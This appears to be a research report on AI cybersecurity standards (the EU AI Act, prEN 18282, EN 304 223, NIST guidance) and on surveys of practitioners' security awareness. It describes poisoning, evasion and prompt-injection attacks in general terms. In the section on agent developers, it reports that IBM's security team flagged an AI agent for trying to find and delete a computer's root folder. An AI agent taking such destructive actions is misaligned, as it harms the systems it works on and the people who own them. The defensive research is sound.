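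The EU has delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems because the standards were not ready. The duties for systems in eight listed areas, including employment, will now apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) gives August 2028 as the other new deadline, and the European Parliament expects the Act to take full effect that year (*AI Act*, 2025). The delay weakens providers' incentive to learn the requirements now.

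### What the draft cybersecurity standard contains

The prEN 18282 project began on 5 November 2024, according to DIN. The draft follows the wording of Article 15 closely. For each of the five types of attack in the Act, it has separate sections on how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. A chapter on testing covers when to test, how much to assume the attacker knows, red teaming, and acceptance criteria. EN 304 223 has no acceptance criteria, so this chapter could give assessors much of what they lack. According to CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026), the standard will provide "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure is adequate.

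If a technique in the draft is not reasonably attainable, the provider can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This makes the standard less likely to go out of date, but assessors may disagree about what counts as a justification. The draft also has little coverage of generative AI systems, which many practitioners now build. It defines direct and indirect prompt injection, but its section on threats to generative AI takes up about one of its more than 50 pages, compared with roughly three for data poisoning.

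The draft covers only weaknesses specific to AI and leaves conventional security to other standards. For many products, those will be the standards for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of hardware and software. The European Commission requested them from CEN, CENELEC and ETSI in February 2025. The first, on general principles, came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 others are on the way, according to the Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. The committee put a companion vocabulary out for enquiry in October 2025 (CEN-CENELEC, *prEN 40000-1-1*, 2025). In August 2026, ETSI sent 17 more drafts, on products such as routers and browsers, to 41 organisations (Poireault, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, 2026).

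The two laws overlap. A high-risk AI product that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act also counts, under Article 12 of that act, as meeting the cybersecurity duty in Article 15 of the AI Act, if its declaration of conformity shows that it reaches the required level of protection. Suppose the CV-screening program runs on customers' own computers. Its developer must handle ordinary flaws, such as a weak update mechanism, as well as applicants who word their CVs to exploit the model. Both laws apply in full from December 2027. The developer could start with EN 304 223, but following it creates no presumption of conformity with either law. A small firm might reasonably wait for the harmonised standards, and a survey would then count its staff as unaware.

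### What respondents and workshop participants wanted

When the UK government consulted on a voluntary code followed by a global standard, 80% of the 116 respondents who answered the question supported the approach, 11% opposed it and 9% did not know. Each of the 12 draft principles had at least 83% support.

The respondents do not represent practitioners in general. The government received 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations, including trade bodies that spoke for many members. Fewer than half of the individuals described themselves as cybersecurity or IT professionals, which comes to about 17 people. Everyone who responded knew about the consultation, so their support is not evidence of awareness elsewhere.

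Respondents repeatedly asked for more detail, but the government attributes these requests to "a minority of stakeholders". It called a theme "frequently cited" if at least 15% of respondents to a question raised it. Only 32 people explained their answer on the overall approach, so five people could be enough to meet that threshold. The government commissioned an implementation guide from Kainos, a technology company, but kept the code itself general to avoid being prescriptive. Other respondents doubted that the market had the skills to implement the code, and a few found the number of government cybersecurity codes confusing.

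American participants had similar requests. *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2026) summarises a January 2026 discussion of NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile. Participants asked for consistent terminology, a profile that would stay stable over time, and practical help such as use cases, among other things. Stability and detail are hard to combine, because detailed advice on a fast-changing technology needs frequent revision. In November, NIST identified from its workshop on AI incidents the further task of clarifying what model developers, deployers and users are each responsible for. If specialists at a federal workshop find this unclear, practitioners may understandably think they are not responsible for security.

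NIST was also slow to report on its workshops. It published the summary of the January workshop on 3 August, after the comment period on the draft had closed. On the same day it published *Workshop Summary Report for “Cyber AI Profile” Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026), which covers the first workshop, apparently the one in April 2025.

### What the leading developers follow

Leading AI companies write much of their own guidance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a framework that describes the dangerous capabilities they test for and the protections they will add if a model has those capabilities. A company can revise its framework whenever it likes, which suits fast development but also means that the company sets the standard its own models must meet.

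The EU has adopted part of this approach. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for providers of the most powerful models to write Safety and Security Frameworks. Each framework must specify who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance. Even this single commitment needed explaining, and the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) provides a legal analysis of it with a detailed checklist.

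In 2024 RAND, a US research institute, published a scale of five security levels for protecting model weights, and many in the industry refer to it. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 should stop top-priority operations by the most capable states. The scale is useful because it specifies the type of attacker, which EN 304 223 does not. But it addresses theft of the weights, and a model that is very hard to steal could still follow instructions hidden in an email. The scale is also little use to a retailer that rents its model from another firm.

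Companies also cooperate through the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), which develops shared guidance and tools. Its founding members in 2024 included Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI. In April 2026 CoSAI joined NIST, OWASP and others in an initiative called MOSAIC, which aims to align the existing documents. The SANS Institute, a security training organisation that co-hosted the founding meeting, quotes van der Veer as saying that the job "is not to build another framework". MOSAIC chose GitHub, a site that software developers already use, as its communication platform. That could help the guidance reach practitioners, although the founding meeting was by invitation only.

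The people closest to the leading developers rank other security projects above standards. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report by RAND and the security firm Irregular, drew on interviews and a workshop with 14 participants from industry, government and civil society. The participants rated possible projects for importance, and seven other experts judged how difficult each would be. A hub that would collect trusted tools, guidance and teaching materials came first for cost-effectiveness, and specifications for rigorous red teaming came second. "Establish AI security standards" came seventh, and it was not in the top ten for importance.

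The ranking fits the view that practitioners struggle to find and use existing documents. But it comes from a small group, and cost-effectiveness also depended on how much others were already doing, so standards may rank low partly because many committees are working on them. Irregular sells red teaming and audits, and the report discloses that several recommendations, including those on red teaming and standards, could expand Irregular's market. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

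### "AI" and "SI" in US documents

NIST now writes "SI" (super intelligence) instead of "AI" under the executive order of 29 September 2026, which covers websites, reports and policy documents across the federal government. The order does not change the law, and for now "super intelligence" means what the existing statutory definition of AI covers. Dickey warns in *AI by any other name?* that organisations will have to manage two vocabularies, because statutes, state laws, contracts and supplier questionnaires still say "AI".

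Agencies do not have to rewrite older documents, so NIST's publications now use both "AI" and "SI". Its August report on the January workshop uses "AI", and its November report on incidents uses "SI". European and British documents still use "AI". A security officer who wants everything NIST has written on the subject now has to search for both terms.

"SI" is also a poor search term. It usually stands for the International System of Units, on which NIST is the US authority. In NIST's catalogue of security controls, it is the prefix for system and information integrity, as in SI-07, the integrity check in the pump example. A search for "NIST SI controls" could return controls that any computer system needs.

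The order came too late to explain why practitioners did not know the guidance in earlier years, but it may lower scores in later surveys unless researchers ask about documents such as the Cyber AI Profile under both names.

### The case for a slow process

A harmonised standard changes what a company has to prove in law, so the Commission checks whether the standard's wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether others could reproduce its tests. If CEN-CENELEC had rushed out the February 2025 drafts and the Commission had accepted them, providers could have claimed the presumption of conformity by following requirements that officials considered flawed. People whose job applications are screened by an AI system may be better off with a late standard than a weak one.

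A slow process also gives people outside the largest companies time to take part. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* uses the history of the internet's technical standards to argue that broad participation sustains a standard's legitimacy and adoption. Agreeing on shared wording also takes time. The EU draft takes its definition of data poisoning from the draft of ISO/IEC 27090, so an engineer who learns the term from one document can use it with the other.

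The argument is weaker if few outsiders use the time. A small firm can take part in a two-month comment period more easily than in three years of meetings, and CEN-CENELEC's shortcut removes a formal vote but not the long drafting stage. ETSI was quicker partly because EN 304 223 does not address how much resistance to attack is enough, which is the hardest question and one that a faster procedure would not have answered.

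One compromise is to put lasting requirements in a formal standard and the attacks and test methods in a document that experts can update every few months. OWASP's AI Exchange already works this way alongside ISO/IEC 27090. This would be harder for the AI Act because companies would want the presumption of conformity to cover the updates, and the Commission would have to review each one before giving it legal effect.

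## What machine-learning practitioners say in interviews and questionnaires

Since 2020 researchers have been asking people who build machine-learning systems what they know about security, and later papers often cite the answers as evidence of low awareness. But awareness can mean knowing how attacks work, which defences exist, what the standards are, or who is responsible for applying them. A practitioner may know one of these without knowing the others. An engineer could, for example, explain data poisoning in detail without having heard of the AI security standard EN 304 223.

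### Studies from 2020 to 2023

In one of the earliest studies, *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives*, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues (2020) at Microsoft interviewed people at 28 organisations. At each one they spoke to the developer in charge of building models and the person responsible for securing the infrastructure, though in some organisations one person did both jobs. Eighteen of the organisations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity. All of the organisations knew the Security Development Lifecycle, a common process for writing secure software.

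These organisations should have known more than most, but only five said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems and wanted guidance. (The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28, but its table and detailed findings give 22 of 25.) Many security analysts assumed that popular toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch were already secure against these attacks. Kumar and colleagues proposed a searchable catalogue of attacks on machine learning, which MITRE's ATLAS has since provided.

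For *I Never Thought About Securing My Machine Learning Systems*, Boenisch, Battis and colleagues (2021) ran an online questionnaire from July to October 2020 and advertised it on social media, including machine-learning groups on Reddit and LinkedIn. Of the 1,471 people who opened the link, 94 finished the questionnaire. The researchers removed 11 students, leaving a sample of 83. Some later papers incorrectly give the sample as 72.

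The questionnaire named and briefly explained four attacks, including poisoning and evasion. Even with this prompting, 24% of respondents had never heard of any of them. Up to half of the respondents had implemented general defences such as access control, but only a few had used methods specific to machine learning, such as training a model on adversarial examples. Most did not know the techniques for keeping training data private.

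Boenisch and colleagues also combined the answers into an awareness score, with a median of 0.39. The scale runs from 0 for the least aware respondent to 1 for the most aware, so the score compares respondents with one another but does not measure how much they know. It rose with years of experience in machine learning and did not vary significantly with academic degree or company size. Only 30% said they had learned about the subject at university, while 73% said they had learned through practice.

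In *Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning*, Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues (2021) studied how practitioners picture an attack. Two multinational companies refused to take part, so the researchers interviewed 15 people at European start-ups and other small firms. Most participants had PhDs. Each drew the workflow of a real project, from data to finished product, and then marked where an attacker might strike.

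The participants often mixed up attacks on machine learning with ordinary break-ins. One heard "backdoor" and thought of malicious code in a software library, not of a trigger hidden in training data. Another thought an attacker would have to get through Google's cloud infrastructure to poison the data, although the data came from users, so an attacker could have uploaded it. Thirteen of the 15 mentioned a defence, and all 13 named an ordinary one, such as passwords or encryption. Eight mentioned a measure that makes attacks on the model harder, but several used it for another reason. For example, one retrained a model on uncertain cases to improve its accuracy.

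A year later, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) reported a larger survey by some of the same researchers. They recruited 139 practitioners, mainly through direct messages and online communities. The first question was about the most pressing security challenges in the respondent's work and did not name any attack. Seven respondents mentioned poisoning, three mentioned evasion and one mentioned model theft. Far more wrote about data leaks, access control and other general problems. The answers roughly measure unprompted awareness, although someone who knows about evasion may reasonably consider it minor and leave it out.

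In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) investigated why companies had so few defences. They recruited 21 data scientists and engineers on Upwork, a website for freelancers, and paid each $89 for a 90-minute interview. The job advertisement did not mention security, and the interviewers raised the subject only after asking about the participant's education and current project.

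Nearly half of the participants did not know about adversarial machine learning, and only one had ever implemented a defence against it. Most of those who had heard of it came across it by chance, through podcasts, blogs or social media. The three who had encountered it at university could each describe at least one threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms.

### Newer studies

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals in security or machine learning for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*. (This is the paper that describes the Boenisch questionnaire as interviews with 72 people.) They recruited some participants at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and the others through a university's alumni network. They tested five hypotheses.

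| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| A background in security, machine learning or privacy influences concern about attacks | Supported for security, mixed for privacy, not supported for machine learning |
| Professionals learn about the attacks on capture-the-flag platforms | Not supported, since nobody mentioned them |
| Industry security policies follow proper hygiene for these attacks | Not supported |
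| Non-technical factors, such as ethics and money, affect the adoption of security practices | Consistent with the answers, with ethics rated highest |
| Technical factors, such as accuracy and speed, affect the adoption of security practices | Consistent with the answers, with accuracy rated highest |

None of these results is firm, because there were only 12 participants. Seven said they actively kept up with security news, and X and LinkedIn were the most popular sources. Others named blogs, threat bulletins and, in one case, research papers, but the list includes no standards.

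In capture-the-flag challenges, players exploit a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text, the "flag". No professional had mentioned these challenges, but Kakkad and colleagues built two and tried them on 15 students at Carnegie Mellon University. In one, players trained a model by feeding it sentences until it could classify six bakery products with confidence. In the other, they poisoned a bakery's chatbot so that it misidentified the bakery's best-selling cookie.

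Afterwards, more students rejected the statement that machine learning and security are unrelated, and more considered such challenges a good way to learn about machine learning. But the study measured their opinions, not whether they could defend a model. The recruitment poster had also asked for "security or CTF enthusiasts", who may like this kind of exercise more than a typical data scientist would. Nine students had learned about attacks on websites from earlier challenges, but only one had learned about adversarial machine learning, which suggests a gap in the available training.

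For *Trust and Transparency in AI*, McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 professionals in Ireland and the UK, whom they found through their own contacts, and asked them directly about standards. Six worked in IT infrastructure or cybersecurity, three in data analytics, and the rest in jobs such as marketing, product design and customer support. None was a machine-learning engineer, so the study is better evidence of what colleagues and buyers think of standards than of what model developers think.

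Eleven of the 15 participants complained that there were no AI-specific standards for trustworthy AI. One considered ISO/IEC 27001 unsuitable for AI because it assesses controls at a single point in time and does not address threats specific to AI. The complaint about timing applies more to the audit than to the standard, which requires an organisation to keep checking its controls. The complaint about AI threats is stronger. Three participants wanted real-time technical assessment instead of ISO standards in their present form, a view close to ETSI's position on systems that change through retraining.

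Participants also struggled to get assurance from vendors. One participant could test the company's own security but could not verify a data centre's, even by visiting it, and so could not honestly assure clients that the company's AI systems were secure. Ten of the 15 said they had to trust that third parties complied. These participants knew ISO/IEC 27001 well enough to criticise it, so their difficulties did not come simply from ignorance of standards.

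Research on practitioners now includes people who build AI agents. Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, interviewed 35 IBM developers, each from a different product team. The developers ranked five risks to their own product, then chose a risk they had tried to reduce and mapped its causes, its consequences and the controls they used. Ten worried that an agent could misuse or damage the tools and data it was connected to. In one case, IBM's cybersecurity team had flagged an agent for trying to find and delete a computer's root folder. The developers used measures such as access limits and human oversight but had no reliable way to tell whether these worked. Knowing the standards better would have helped them only a little, because official test methods for agents are still immature.

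*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports that developers who used AI to write code without formal guidance had invented their own precautions, such as restricting what the AI coding assistant may do, reviewing its changes one at a time, and asking it about remaining security problems once the code worked. The less experienced developers mostly took no precautions. EN 304 223 also requires restricting permissions, so some of these developers had worked out part of the official advice for themselves.

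### What the studies asked

The table shows which kinds of awareness each study of people who build or manage AI systems covered.

| Study | Participants | Attacks | Defences | Standards | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | 28 organisations | Yes | Yes | No | Raised by participants |
| Boenisch and colleagues | 83 practitioners | Yes | Yes | No, but asked about EU data protection law | Yes |
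| Bieringer and colleagues | 15 practitioners | Yes | Yes | No | Raised by participants |
| Grosse and colleagues | 139 practitioners | Yes | Measures in place | No | No |
| Mink and colleagues | 21 practitioners | Yes | Yes | Only training and certificates | Yes |
| McCormack and colleagues | 15 professionals | Raised by participants | Raised by participants | Yes | Yes |
| Lee and colleagues | 35 developers of agents | As one risk among many | Yes | Only as part of legal compliance | Raised by participants |
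| Kakkad and colleagues | 12 professionals | Yes | Yes | Only company policies | No |

None of the eight studies reports how many practitioners could name a standard for AI security or recognise one by its title. The studies support the claim that many practitioners knew little about attacks and defences, at least until 2023, but they provide much less evidence about knowledge of standards. A paper that cites them to show that practitioners do not know the standards overstates their findings. The closest evidence is an earlier study that Lee and colleagues cite, in which AI practitioners were confused about which governance frameworks applied to their work.

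The age of the studies is also a problem. Fieldwork for at least five of the eight predates the first joint government guidelines, released in November 2023, and Kakkad and colleagues were already recruiting that year. The participants mostly built predictive models, such as sales forecasts and image classifiers. Those who have since moved to language models may have learned about prompt injection from the news, so the older figures could understate what practitioners know about attacks today.

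Self-selection probably worked in the other direction. Boenisch and colleagues paid nothing and told people the subject in advance, and they acknowledge that this may have attracted people already interested in it. Nine people looked at the Grosse questionnaire and declined to fill it in, at least some of them because they felt they knew too little. Mink and colleagues kept the subject out of their advertisement, and nearly half of their participants did not know the field. In the Boenisch study, 24% knew none of the four attacks. The questions differed, but the gap is consistent with better-informed people being more likely to respond when the invitation names the subject.

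The interview studies are also too small for percentages to mean much. If seven of 15 start-up employees doubt that anyone would attack them, the attitude is not rare, but the share among all practitioners could be much higher or lower.

### Security as someone else's job

Many participants said that somebody else was responsible for security. Those in the study by Mink and colleagues named the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department or the owner of the company. Four of the 15 people in the Bieringer study did the same, pointing for example to clients or to "other teams". In the Boenisch questionnaire, some respondents at companies of every size said that nobody was responsible. When asked how data protection law had changed their machine-learning work, one respondent said only that they had "checked some boxes" in Amazon's cloud service.

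Passing on responsibility can do harm when the recipient does not accept it or does not know what to do, and this was often true of the security staff whom Kumar and colleagues interviewed. Many expected the makers of the toolkits to have dealt with attacks already, and one organisation that rented its models expected the provider to make them robust. A data scientist could therefore rely on the security team while the team relied on the toolkit. The evidence about data scientists and the evidence about security staff come from different studies, so they do not prove that this happened within any one company. Kumar and colleagues could have checked, because they interviewed both roles at each organisation, but they reported most answers by organisation and not by role.

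Company structure makes the problem worse. A manager at a bank told Mink and colleagues that the information security team and the data scientists had never worked on a project together and lived in different worlds. The manager believed the security team would stop any attack before it reached the models. But the bank's clients could query those models, and a dishonest one might extract training data without breaking into anything. People who collected data often did not know how others would use it, and those who trained models did not know how it had been checked. Attackers can exploit this division by poisoning data, because the poison enters with the data and causes damage only after deployment.

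Responsibility for security can shift even further from developers when they build agents. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports that developers often leave security to the model itself, through vaguely worded prompts, or to end users who cannot fully judge the risks. The paper recommends ready-made tools, such as closed environments that a developer can add with a simple command, on the grounds that the subject is too complex for typical developers to master. If so, teaching every developer the standards would be the wrong remedy. Lee and colleagues found that developers at IBM hesitated over safeguards that seemed to fall outside their responsibilities, even though the company had an AI ethics board and its own governance software.

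Some evidence suggests otherwise. In most of the companies in the Boenisch study, the respondent, a group or a designated expert looked after the security of the models. A few of Mink's participants protected data without being asked, and one spoke of a "code of honor". It is also hard to tell cause from effect. People may ignore security because they think it is someone else's job, but they may think that because nobody has told them that a model can be attacked. When the interviewers explained the attacks, several participants wanted to learn more, which suggests that their earlier indifference came from ignorance. Others still considered the subject outside their field, and the division of labour better explains their indifference.

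Ten of the 15 professionals in the McCormack study wanted clearer lines of responsibility, and some said that departments avoided compliance work because they saw it as paperwork that distracted them from their main goals. Participants also disagreed about who was accountable for an AI system. Some were sure it was the provider, while others thought responsibility became unclear when one firm supplied the data and another built the model. EN 304 223 now assigns most of its principles to developers and system operators, which could settle some of these disagreements if practitioners read it.

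### Weak incentives

All 28 organisations in the Kumar study said that the security of AI mattered to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. In the Boenisch study, 65% of respondents called the security of their models important or very important, but they were no better informed than the other respondents. People can say that security matters without acting on it, so researchers learn more by asking what employers and customers reward. When Bieringer and colleagues asked which goals were on a company's checklist for machine learning, 13 of 14 people named performance and six named security.

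The interviews by Mink and colleagues show how this affects what people learn. Machine learning produces more new research than anyone can read, so practitioners study what a project, a training course or a degree requires. Those requirements almost never included attacks on models. Company training covered passwords and phishing. One engineer had taken security and privacy certificates because they helped convince large clients, which is good evidence that customer demand can make someone learn, though it comes from a single person. At the time, Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate that covered attacks on machine learning, so clients could not have asked for one.

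Defences also take time and money, and some make a model less accurate. One participant said that projects were too short to leave time for them. Another, who worked in defence, estimated that a few specialists and their resources would cost millions of dollars a year. A participant who had worked on models for a bank thought the bank would refuse to lose money through lower accuracy, but another believed that customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could make the whole project collapse. Participants in the Kakkad study rated accuracy as the most important technical factor, which is consistent with the bank participant's view.

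The IBM developers gave a risk higher priority when it threatened the agent's performance, its adoption by users, a client's needs or compliance with regulations. They were reluctant to use safeguards that delayed the product or made it less useful. This suggests that legal requirements for AI security would get their attention, though probably because of the consequences for the business.

Boenisch and colleagues asked 64 practitioners in EU countries how much EU data protection law had changed their machine-learning work, and most answered "not at all". The changes that respondents reported mainly concerned storing, anonymising and documenting data. The law does not mention poisoning or evasion, and many respondents did not handle personal data, so their answers are weak evidence of what a specific duty such as Article 15 of the AI Act would achieve.

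Incentives can also reward obtaining a certificate rather than securing the system. Participants in the McCormack study described company bonuses that depended on certification, and auditors who discussed problems with the client before writing anything official. Two of the 15 spoke of financial pressure on auditors to approve. Where bonuses depend on certification, staff have more reason to learn what an auditor will accept than whether the system would resist an attack. These accounts come from a few people and cannot be generalized to all certification, but they are a reason not to assume that a certification requirement would by itself improve security.

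### Few attacks, and the case for neglect

Of these researchers, only Grosse and colleagues used statistics to test whether a lack of attacks explains low awareness. About 17% of their respondents said somebody had circumvented one of their AI systems. These respondents had more protective measures than the others, which fits the explanation. But they were not significantly more likely to know about adversarial machine learning, nor more concerned about any particular attack.

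The test was weak because few of the reported incidents were attacks on machine learning. Only five of the 139 respondents described one, and two of those doubted that the failure of an autonomous vehicle's image recognition had been intentional. In the clearest case, employees of a partner company who felt threatened by automation stalled or sabotaged the labelling of training data. The survey also took place at a single point in time, so it cannot show whether the incidents or the protective measures came first.

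These low numbers support the argument that neglect was reasonable. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), from universities and companies including Meta, wrote that real attackers use simple tactics against systems that rely on machine learning, so security staff have not prioritised defences from academic research. A security analyst in the Kumar study made the same point, naming targeted phishing and malware as the main threats and calling adversarial machine learning "futuristic". With a limited budget, it makes sense to deal with phishing first. Bieringer and colleagues also accept that their participants' lack of concern may mean harmful attacks were rare.

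Many practitioners had specific reasons for their lack of concern. In the Grosse survey, the most common reason for dismissing poisoning was that outsiders could not reach the training data. This is a sound reason not to worry about outside attackers if a company collects all its data itself, but a disgruntled employee could still poison the data.

Neglect is reasonable only if the practitioner has judged the risk correctly, and some had not. One engineer in the Mink study, whose firm let outsiders query its models, believed that only someone who had broken into the company's internal systems could carry out evasion, but an attacker can find a misleading input by querying the model from outside. Five respondents in the Grosse survey dismissed evasion with arguments about training data, which evasion doesn't affect. Even practitioners who reason correctly need to know how often attacks happen,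 and no participant in the Mink study monitored their models for attacks. A member of Bieringer's sample thought poisoning was not really a concern because the company had not observed much of it.

Mink and colleagues list attacks that had succeeded by 2023. Attackers poisoned the malware detector VirusTotal so that it flagged harmless files, impersonated customers of the Chinese financial company Ant Group by fooling its facial recognition, and taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) states that attacks are significantly more frequent than many practitioners realise. It also argues that security still depends largely on what individual practitioners know, because standards are inadequate.

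Language models have further weakened the case for ignoring attacks on AI. Apruzzese and colleagues were responding to research on sophisticated attacks that few criminals would bother with, but prompt injection needs only an instruction in plain English. If real attackers prefer simple tactics, we should expect them to use it. Microsoft's security team calls indirect prompt injection one of the most common techniques in real incidents, according to *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (2026). A company can perhaps still ignore most attacks on models if it forecasts sales from its own records, but not if its assistant reads customers' emails.

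The argument from rarity applies only to expensive, specialised defences, not to basic measures such as keeping an inventory of models, limiting access and testing before release. These measures make up much of EN 304 223 and also protect against ordinary attackers.

Knowing about security and privacy problems did not seem to make developers more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed 201 developers who use coding agents, which can edit files and run commands with the user's approval. Some 73% knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, such as generated code that contained passwords or other secrets. Of those, 70% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who reported none.

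Knowing about incidents may not have made anyone careless, since heavy users may both hear of more incidents and get used to clicking "approve". Hearing about an incident also differs from suffering one, and these developers use agents but do not necessarily build them. Still, not having heard of incidents cannot explain why so many developers who know about them approve actions without checking. High stakes do not seem to be enough to make developers check either, since the 65 respondents whose software could cause physical, medical or operational harm if it failed reported approving six of the seven types of action without close review more often than the other respondents did.

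## What national and industry surveys measure

Academic studies of machine-learning practitioners barely covered standards. Government departments and trade bodies ask organisations which documents they know, where they get advice and which frameworks they follow, and they reach many more people. But most of their respondents run small firms, manage IT or sell security services rather than build AI systems, so their answers are better evidence about buyers, system operators and security staff than about model developers.

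### AI security practices in UK businesses

For DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), IFF Research interviewed 350 businesses that used AI or planned to, by telephone, in January and February 2024. Interviewers asked to speak to the person responsible for cyber security. Of the 239 businesses already using AI, 40% had security practices specifically for it, 47% had none and 13% were unsure. Businesses that had bought off-the-shelf products were less likely to have such practices (31%).

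Some of these practices may have had little to do with AI. Interviewers asked the 150 businesses that had or planned AI-specific practices what those practices were. The practice named most often was firewalls for AI (27%), while 29% did not know. Only 2% mentioned staff training.

Among businesses with no such practices or plans, 14% had not considered the matter or did not know enough about it, 14% did not use AI for anything sensitive, and 10% thought, with some reason, that their general security covered AI.

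The survey also asked all 350 businesses which security features they expected AI companies to build into their products. Of these, 39% expected none in particular and 33% were unsure. Suppliers with customers like these have little commercial reason to learn a security standard, which fits the explanation that incentives are weak.

The only guidance the survey covered was general standards. The payment card industry's data security standard was the most common (34%), followed by Cyber Essentials, a UK certification scheme for basic technical safeguards (29%), the ISO 27000 series (18%) and any NIST standard (14%). About a quarter of businesses followed none of the listed standards. The list included no AI security documents, few of which existed at the time. The first joint government guidelines were two months old, and the UK code was a year away.

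These businesses do not represent the whole economy. DSIT picked sectors where AI use was likely or where an attack could do the most harm, deliberately included many medium and large firms, and did not weight the answers to correct for this. Of the 10,924 businesses that IFF called, 350 took part and 1,059 dropped out because they had no plans for AI.

DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) has a larger and more representative sample. The research company Ipsos selected businesses at random, interviewed 2,112 of them between August and December 2025, and weighted the answers to match the UK business population. The survey excluded sole traders and public bodies other than schools, colleges and universities, so it does not cover NHS hospitals. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Compliance review of statistics from the Cyber Security Breaches Survey* (2026) calls the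 survey an important source of evidence. DSIT puts the margin of error for the full business sample at 2.6 percentage points or less. However, the response rate was only 13%, even after Ipsos adjusted for unusable and ineligible contacts, and businesses with little interest in security may have been more likely to refuse.

The 2025/2026 survey was the first in the series with a section on AI. It found that 21% of businesses had adopted some AI tools, 4% were in the process and 6% were actively considering it. Among these three groups combined (31% of businesses), 24% had security practices to manage the risks of using AI, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. About 7% of all UK businesses therefore had such practices (24% of 31%).

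The 7% is low partly because 45% of businesses consider AI irrelevant to them. The 24% includes businesses that are only considering AI and so have no AI systems to protect yet. If every business with such practices had already adopted AI, they would make up about 35% of adopters, so the share among adopters is probably no higher than that. The 40% in the earlier survey can't be used to measure a decline, because that sample contained more large firms. Neither survey measured whether the practices worked, and a rule against pasting customer records into a chatbot would presumably count as a practice.

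Ipsos also held 44 longer interviews in October and November 2025. One interviewee, from a large travel and tourism business, said, "The government needs to establish a standard [AI] framework." The UK code had been out for at least eight months by then. The interviewee may not have known about it, or may have wanted binding rules, since DSIT reports that some organisations were waiting for stronger regulation before trying AI.

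### Where businesses get advice

In the breaches survey, 44% of businesses had sought outside advice on cyber security threats in the past year. The most common source by far was an external consultant or IT or security provider, which 27% of all businesses mentioned. Only 4% mentioned any government or public body, 4% had searched online, and 1% named the NCSC.

The 1% is a poor measure of how many businesses have heard of the NCSC. Interviewers conducted 96% of the business interviews by telephone and did not read out a list of answers, although the online version showed one. A manager who knew the NCSC well but had not consulted it that year had no reason to mention it. Others may have received its advice through a consultant without knowing the source.

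Reliance on consultants rises with size, from 24% of micro businesses (one to nine employees) to 39% of small businesses and 51% of medium ones. External providers do cyber security work for 48% of all businesses and 70% of medium ones. In the longer interviews, the chief executive of one small business said that the IT provider has "the final say", and the owner of a micro business had asked their grandchildren for advice.

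These arrangements make it less surprising that many businesses don't know the standards. Someone who hires an electrician does not usually read the wiring regulations. But relying on a provider works only if the provider knows and applies the standards, and just 15% of businesses formally review the cyber security risks from their immediate suppliers.

Some smaller businesses had tried official guidance and thought it was written for organisations with larger systems. They wanted simple, step-by-step instructions, and one owner asked for a guide that would just set out what a small business needs to think about. These comments support the explanation that no usable document exists, at least for the smallest firms, which would have to work through the 72 provisions of EN 304 223. A quality manager at a medium-sized business worried instead that government advice might reach "a saturation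 point".

### Recognising a title

The breaches survey also measured prompted awareness of several government initiatives. The best known was Cyber Aware, a publicity campaign that 30% of businesses recognised. The *Software Security Code of Practice*, which sets out what organisations that develop or sell software should do, came second with 22%. Cyber Essentials and the government's *10 Steps to Cyber Security* each had 17%, and a code on cyber governance for boards had 16%.

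The list omitted the AI Security Code of Practice, although the government had published it in January 2025, before either of the other two codes. The survey therefore provides no official estimate of how many UK businesses know the AI code. Its AI results cover adoption and risk practices but not guidance. Adding the code to next year's list would be easy. The most useful figure would be awareness among businesses that have adopted AI, because most others have no reason to know the code.

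The result for the software code is the nearest substitute, but it may be too high. The code had been out for only three to seven months when respondents answered, but 21% of micro businesses recognised it, compared with 14% for Cyber Essentials, which has been in the survey for years. In large businesses, 64% knew Cyber Essentials and 51% knew the software code. Respondents in large businesses are more likely to work in IT, while those in micro businesses are mostly owners and managers, some of whom may have said yes to a title that merely sounded familiar. A survey could test for this by including an invented title.

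Of the businesses that recognised at least one piece of government guidance, 38% had changed something as a result. Another 46% had done nothing, up from 39% a year earlier. False recognition could explain part of this, because people cannot act on a document they only think they have heard of. The share of businesses that recognised at least one item also rose, from 38% to 58%, probably in part because the list now included two more codes.

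A business can also follow good practice without knowing the document that recommends it. About 24% of businesses reported technical controls in all five areas that Cyber Essentials covers, but only 17% had heard of the scheme, so at least 7% seem to have the controls without having heard of it. Some businesses could likewise be following the AI code without knowing it exists.

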